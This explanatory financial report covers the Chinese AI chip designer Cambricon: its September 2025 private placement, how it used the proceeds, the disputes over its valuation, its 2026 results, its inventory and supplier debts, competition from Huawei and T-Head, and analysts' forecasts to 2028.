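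In this kind of auction, the seller accepts bids from the highest down until it has sold everything, and all the successful bidders pay the price of the last bid accepted. The official report on the sale (Cambricon) lists every bid. Twelve investors bid 1,200 yuan or more a share, for a total of 3.86 billion yuan. The next-highest bid came from E Fund Management, for 2.18 billion yuan of shares at 1,195.02 yuan each. Only 128 million yuan of shares were left, so E Fund received about 6% of what it had asked for, but its bid set the price for all 13 buyers.

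GF Fund Management bought the most, 1.21 billion yuan worth, or 30% of the total. The Swiss bank UBS came second with 435 million yuan, followed by New China Asset Management, an insurance investor, with 420 million. The buyers paid by 25 September and had to hold the shares for at least six months. Caixin's *Cambricon Raises $560 Million in Fresh Capital for AI Chip Development* (2025) reported the completed placement in October.

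The price was 12% below the 20-day average and 25% below the close of 28 August. Less than a month after the company's warning, professional investors paid close to 1,200 yuan a share for stock they could not sell until the following spring. This is some evidence that short-term speculators alone did not set the August price, although the buyers got a discount for the wait.

The sale diluted existing shareholders only slightly. Cambricon sold 3,334,946 new shares, which increased the total by 0.8%, from 418.4 million to 421.7 million. The 5% limit would have allowed almost 21 million new shares. Chen Tianshi's direct stake fell from 28.57% to 28.35%.

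Because of the rally, Cambricon raised 2.4 times as much money in 2025 as in its previous placement, in April 2023, while selling about a quarter as many shares. According to the company, the 2023 placement raised 1.67 billion yuan from 13.8 million shares sold at 121.10 yuan each. At that price, Cambricon would have needed to issue nearly 33 million shares, or 7.9% of the total, to raise the 2025 amount, which the 5% limit would not have allowed.

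### What Cambricon has done with the money

The chip project is to produce four chips by October 2028. One is for training large AI models and two are for running them, including one that specialises in models that handle images and sound as well as text. The fourth is a switch chip, which passes data between many accelerators so that they can work on one task. Cambricon also wants to develop advanced packaging, a way of combining several pieces of silicon in one component. It told the exchange that packaging and faster connections could help Chinese companies narrow the gap with foreign leaders at the level of whole systems. This matters to Cambricon because it cannot use the most advanced factories. The software project is to make the chips easier to program and will not earn revenue of its own.

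By the end of 2025, Cambricon had put only 27 million yuan into the chip project and 1 million into the software project, out of a combined 3.5 billion. It had spent the 447 million yuan meant for general working capital and borrowed another 1 billion from the project funds for the same purpose, for up to twelve months. The remaining 2.5 billion or so was mostly in bank deposits. The company had told the exchange that the projects were urgent, though three months is a short time in a three-year project.

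On 24 July 2026 the board took 1.31 billion yuan out of the plan's salary budget. It moved 1.16 billion of this into equipment, almost 30% of what the placement had raised after costs. The remaining 150 million went to prototypes and testing, which reversed part of the previous year's cut. Cambricon said the changes would use the money more efficiently. They did not need a shareholder vote, because the total for each project stayed the same.

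Cambricon raised the equipment budget for the chip project from 21 million to 781 million yuan. This is hard to reconcile with what it told the exchange a year earlier, when it said the budget was small because the project could largely reuse machines the company already owned. Its needs may have changed as the business grew, but the exchange had approved the sale based on a budget that put most of the money into researchers' pay.

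## The dispute over Cambricon's valuation and the results of 2026

In its August 2025 warning, Cambricon gave its trailing price-earnings ratio as 5,117.75. Its market capitalisation at the close on 28 August was about 664 billion yuan, so the ratio implies a profit of about 130 million yuan over four quarters. Cambricon earned that much in the four quarters to March 2025, when losses of 497 million yuan in the first two quarters offset most of the 627 million yuan profit in the last two.

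Later profits give very different ratios for the same market capitalisation.

| Profit used | Million yuan | Ratio at 664 billion yuan |
|---|---|---|
| Four quarters to March 2025 | 130 | about 5,117 |
| Four quarters to June 2025 | 1,116 | about 600 |
| Calendar year 2025 | 2,059 | about 320 |
| Four quarters to September 2026 | 4,169 | about 160 |

For anyone buying on 28 August, the right ratio was 600, because the second-quarter profit was already public and nobody yet knew the profits in the last two rows. Multiplying the second quarter's profit by four gives a more optimistic ratio of about 240, but quarterly profit then fell for the rest of the year. Even 240 was high compared with the industry ratio of 89 given in the warning, so buyers needed profit to grow many times over within a few years.

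### Goldman Sachs's target of 1,835 yuan

Those who defended the price expected Chinese companies to keep replacing Nvidia's chips and Cambricon to win a good part of the orders. Goldman Sachs shared this view and, on 24 August 2025, raised its twelve-month price target from 1,223 to 1,835 yuan. According to Deep News' *Goldman Sachs Raises Cambricon Technologies Target Price to 1835 Yuan* (2025), it did so because Chinese cloud companies were spending much more (Tencent's capital spending had risen 119% in a year), AI developers wanted more than one chip supplier, and Cambricon was committing more money to research. *Cambricon's Shares Jump After Chinese AI Chip Firm Posts Record First-Half Profit* (Xu, 2025) reports that Goldman also raised its forecasts of Cambricon's profit by 59% for 2025 and by 28% and 29% for the next two years.

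Goldman based the target on 2030, when it expected Cambricon's profit margins to be closer to those of Nvidia and AMD. It forecast that year's EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation) at 22% of revenue and multiplied it by 65. It then discounted the result to 2026 at 12.7% a year and adjusted for cash and debt. This valued the business at 14.3 times 2030 revenue before discounting and about nine times after. At 1,835 yuan a share the company would be worth 768 billion yuan, so Goldman must have expected 2030 revenue of roughly 85 billion yuan, thirteen times what Cambricon earned in 2025.

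The multiple of 65 is the weak part of Goldman's valuation. Goldman had previously used 49, and attributed the increase to a "market revaluation of China's AI supply chain". This change alone would have raised the target from 1,223 to about 1,620 yuan, roughly two-thirds of the total increase. So the target rose mostly because investors were paying more for similar companies, which is a poor reason to think Cambricon's own price was justified. Even Goldman's pessimistic case assumed that chip shipments would grow about 60% a year to 1.3 million in 2030, giving a target of 1,211 yuan. The optimistic case assumed growth of 90% a year to 3.5 million, giving a target of 3,934 yuan.

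Goldman's profit forecast for 2026 was too low. Its price target valued Cambricon at 253 times forecast profit, which implies a forecast of about 3.0 billion yuan, and Cambricon earned more than that in nine months.

### Results for the first nine months of 2026

Revenue for the first nine months slightly more than doubled from a year earlier to 9.53 billion yuan, and net profit rose 131% to 3.71 billion, according to the company's third-quarter report, *2026年第三季度报告* (2026). Amounts in the table are in millions of yuan.

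| Quarter | Revenue | Net profit | Net profit without one-off items | Operating cash flow | Net profit, four quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2026 | 2,885 | 1,013 | 934 | 834 | 2,717 |
| Q2 2026 | 3,111 | 1,298 | 1,232 | −523 | 3,332 |
| Q3 2026 | 3,531 | 1,404 | 1,358 | −84 | 4,169 |

After a plateau in late 2025, revenue rose 53% from the previous quarter in the first quarter of 2026, 8% in the second and 13.5% in the third. Profit rose 28% and then 8%. The China Securities Journal's *国产AI芯片龙头，业绩同比增长147%，存货超百亿元* (2026) describes quarter-to-quarter growth as slowing, which is true of profit, but revenue growth picked up in the third quarter.

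The quality of the profit also improved, with one-off items making up 5% of it, compared with 14% in 2025. But profit was still higher than it would otherwise have been, because Cambricon again paid almost no income tax and raised research spending by only 45% while sales doubled. If research spending had stayed at the previous year's 18.3% of revenue, nine-month profit would have been about 14% lower.

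### Customers, factories and unsold stock

Sceptics mostly accepted that demand for Chinese chips was real but doubted that Cambricon could turn it into lasting profits, partly because it depended on a few customers, most of them new in 2025. The usual reply is that a growing supplier should have new customers. The 2026 figures support this only slightly, because Chinese quarterly reports don't break sales down by customer. Advance payments from customers stood at 141 million yuan at the end of September, up from almost nothing at the start of the year, but that was 4% of one quarter's revenue and less than at the end of June.

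The more serious doubt was whether Cambricon could make enough chips. Analysts cited by Smith in October 2025 thought a full year of its production capacity might not satisfy even one large client. Liu and Han (2025) wrote in Caixin, two weeks after the August peak, that the company had to prove it could deliver at scale. Revenue has since doubled, so the capacity shortage was less severe than the most pessimistic analysts feared, but it may still be limiting sales. Caixin reported that Morgan Stanley cut its price target for Cambricon in August 2026 because its survey of the supply chain suggested deliveries were lower than expected. The bank thought the slow expansion of production and the supply of memory chips might be the causes.

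Cambricon's inventory rose from 4.94 billion yuan at the end of 2025 to 11.66 billion at the end of September 2026. Analysts at Huachuang Securities, who kept their positive rating on Cambricon in August, saw the increase as strategic stockpiling. The calculation that Chen and Li used in 2025 partly supports the analysts' view. At a gross margin of 55%, selling this inventory would bring in about 26 billion yuan. The same method gave about 11 billion yuan for the inventory at the end of 2025, and Cambricon sold goods worth 9.5 billion yuan in the next nine months.

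However, the inventory is growing faster than sales. At the third quarter's pace, it would last more than seven quarters, compared with fewer than six at the end of 2025. This growth would make sense if Cambricon is preparing for a large increase in deliveries. It would also fit Morgan Stanley's explanation, since a company short of one component can't finish its products and has to hold the other parts in stock.

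Cambricon bought much of this inventory on credit. Its notes payable, which are promises to pay suppliers on a fixed date, rose from 351 million to 4.97 billion yuan in nine months, and its other debts to suppliers rose from 765 million to 1.83 billion. Together these came to 6.8 billion yuan, while the company had 4.4 billion in cash and short-term investments, presumably including money from the placement that it had set aside for research. It had also paid suppliers 3.0 billion in advance. Operating cash flow for the nine months was positive, at 228 million yuan, but only because so many bills were not yet due. Cambricon will have to sell a good part of the inventory to pay them. A fall in demand, which in 2025 would have meant write-downs and lower profit, could now also leave the company short of cash.

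### Software, Huawei and customers' own chips

Developers have written most AI software for Nvidia's chips, so a company that switches to another brand must adapt and retest its programs. A commentary on the website of China's state broadcaster, published on 30 June 2026 to mark a record for Cambricon's shares, said Chinese chips were good enough for running AI models. It said China still lagged in the hardware for training the most advanced models and in the software and community around Chinese chips.

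Defenders of the shares reply that Chinese AI developers are now helping to close the gap. Cambricon's chips had passed a compatibility test with DeepSeek's models by August 2025, according to Deep News. By late 2026, Chinese model developers and chip designers were adapting their software and hardware to each other, according to research by the broker Orient Securities described in Yicai's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand* (2026). Customers have spent twice as much on Cambricon's chips as in 2025, despite the weaker software. But most of them could not freely buy Nvidia's chips, so their orders don't show which they would choose.

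Competition from other Chinese chips is harder to answer because it doesn't depend on Nvidia. Smith estimates that Huawei shipped 300,000 to 400,000 Ascend AI chips in 2024, compared with a little over 10,000 accelerators from Cambricon. Alibaba, which press reports have named as a Cambricon customer, designs its own chips through its subsidiary T-Head. Orient Securities reported that leading Chinese developers, faced with new limits on renting foreign chips, planned to adopt Huawei's and Alibaba's chips faster. According to Zhao Xi of Yinghao Asset Management, investors expect Huawei's monthly capacity for its newest chips to rise from tens of thousands to more than 100,000. Such an increase could ease the shortage that has helped Cambricon sell everything it can make.

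Internet companies may prefer to buy chips from Cambricon because, unlike Huawei and Alibaba, it doesn't compete with them in cloud services. Cambricon also kept pace with the other listed chip designers in 2026. Hygon, which makes general-purpose processors as well as accelerators, increased its nine-month revenue by 58%, about half Cambricon's rate. MetaX expected its revenue to double, but only to about 3 billion yuan. Huawei's chip business doesn't publish comparable accounts, so these figures don't show how Cambricon performed against it.

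### Two records and a second warning

Cambricon's shares rose by the 20% daily limit to 1,699.96 yuan on 30 April 2026, the day after the first-quarter results, as Yicai's *Cambricon's Stock Soars to Record High* (2026) reported. Adjusted for the May 2026 share issue, the 28 August 2025 close is about 1,066 yuan and the April 2026 record is about 1,141 yuan.

On 30 June the shares closed at 1,595.55 yuan. A holding was worth 50% more than in August 2025, although the share price was almost the same as that month's 1,587.91 yuan. Cambricon became the first STAR Market company with a market capitalisation above 1 trillion yuan.

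That evening Cambricon issued another warning to investors, saying that its shares had risen much more than the market and might fall. It gave its trailing price-earnings ratio as 368.97, compared with about 74 for software companies and 75 for makers of electronic equipment. In 2025 it had compared itself only with software companies. The ratio was far lower than in the first warning, even though the company was worth about 50% more, because profit over the previous four quarters had risen from 130 million to 2.7 billion yuan. Cambricon also warned that shortages were driving up the price of its materials.

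The shares closed at 1,199.93 yuan on 7 August, the day Cambricon published its half-year results. That was within 3% of Goldman's twelve-month target, which was 1,232 yuan after adjusting for the share issue and had two weeks left to run. The price kept falling, to 932.20 yuan by 23 October. Yicai's report on Cambricon's third-quarter results put the fall since the June high at 37.1%, but it was 42% based on closing prices.

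Cambricon's shares fell even though its profit was growing. Four-quarter profit rose by 53% between the June warning and the third-quarter report, but investors were paying much less for each yuan of earnings. The market capitalisation on 23 October was 586 billion yuan, or about 140 times that profit. Ge (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, attributes the fall to fears that the AI boom was a bubble and that spending on data centres would not pay off. Investors were also paying less for other companies' earnings. Hygon's shares had closed at 370.30 yuan on the day of Cambricon's June record, according to Yicai's *Chinese AI Chip Startup Cambricon Is First Star Market Stock to Hit…* (2026). By 27 October they had fallen by about half, to 187 yuan, although Hygon's profit was growing too.

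### Who had gained by October 2026

The table compares several purchase dates with the close on 23 October 2026. It leaves out dividends, which were very small.

| Time of purchase | Price then, in yuan | Adjusted price | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | about 135 | 91 | about +930% |
| End of 2024 | about 658 | 442 | +111% |
| 28 July 2025 | about 679 | 456 | +105% |
| 28 August 2025 | 1,587.91 | 1,066 | −13% |
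| Private placement, September 2025 | 1,195.02 | 802 | +16% |
| 30 April 2026 | 1,699.96 | 1,141 | −18% |
| 30 June 2026 | 1,595.55 | 1,595.55 | −42% |

Investors who bought a month before the August 2025 peak had doubled their money, while those who bought at the peak had lost an eighth of theirs. The company's quarterly profit had also doubled in that time. Buyers at the peak who expected rapid growth were right about the business, but the price they paid already reflected that growth.

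The placement buyers did better because they bought at a discount. Even so, at the end of March 2026, shortly before they could sell, they were down 18%, with the adjusted share price at about 659 yuan. A month later they were up 42%, and at the June record their investment had doubled in value.

The shares recovered in November. On the afternoon of the 27th they were up 16% for the day at 1,093.91 yuan, according to Zheng's *寒武纪股价重回1000元以上* (2026). At that price, the August 2025 buyers were slightly ahead after fifteen months, and the ratio was about 165. News about Cambricon itself probably had little to do with the jump. The nine most heavily traded mainland shares all rose at least 5% that day, according to the financial site JRJ's *11月27日9股成交额超过百亿* (2026). Yicai linked the rally in Chinese chip shares around that time to the tighter US export rules and hopes for Huawei's production.

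### The 100 billion yuan target and Morningstar's forecast

After publishing its third-quarter results, Cambricon reminded investors of its target of at least 100 billion yuan in total revenue over 2026 to 2028, according to Yicai's *Cambricon Announces Record Third-Quarter Results Amid AI Boom* (2026). The target is a condition of share awards for staff, and the company has not promised investors that it will meet it. Cambricon issued the reminder when its shares were down 42%, which suggests that it also wanted to support the price.

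Revenue would have to grow about 108% a year from 6.50 billion yuan in 2025 to reach the target of about 100 billion yuan over 2026–2028. It grew at close to that rate in the first nine months of 2026. But if fourth-quarter revenue only matches the third quarter's, the 2026 total will be about 13 billion yuan, leaving 87 billion for the next two years, or roughly 28 billion in 2027 and 59 billion in 2028. Cambricon's September 2026 inventory would cover most of the 2027 figure if the company can sell it at current margins. Sales in 2028 would depend on manufacturing capacity that the company may not have yet.

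Morningstar, an investment research company, began covering Chinese AI chip designers on 3 December 2026 and called their shares "grossly overvalued". It believes the companies have no "moat", its term for a competitive advantage that lasts for years. Morningstar's *Cambricon Technologies Corp Ltd Class A Analysis* ranks Cambricon third in China by number of accelerators, behind Huawei and T-Head, with 7% of the domestic market in 2025. Morningstar expects this share to peak at 17% by 2027 and revenue to grow an average of 89% a year to 2028. From 2030 to 2035, it expects the number of chips Cambricon sells to grow only 8% a year, more slowly than the market, as Huawei and the internet companies' own chips gain market share.

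These forecasts are close to the company's ambitions for the next two years. Growth of 89% a year would bring in about 79 billion yuan of revenue over the three years, a fifth less than the target, including 44 billion in 2028. If Cambricon kept 39% of revenue as profit, as it did in the first nine months of 2026, it would earn about 17 billion yuan in 2028. The late-November share price valued the company at 40 times that profit, and at about 30 times the profit it would make if it met its own target. Both calculations assume that Cambricon still pays no tax and that Huawei's expansion doesn't push down its prices. Paying 30 or 40 times 2028 profit can be reasonable for a company that keeps growing quickly, but it is very hard to justify if sales growth then slows to 8%.
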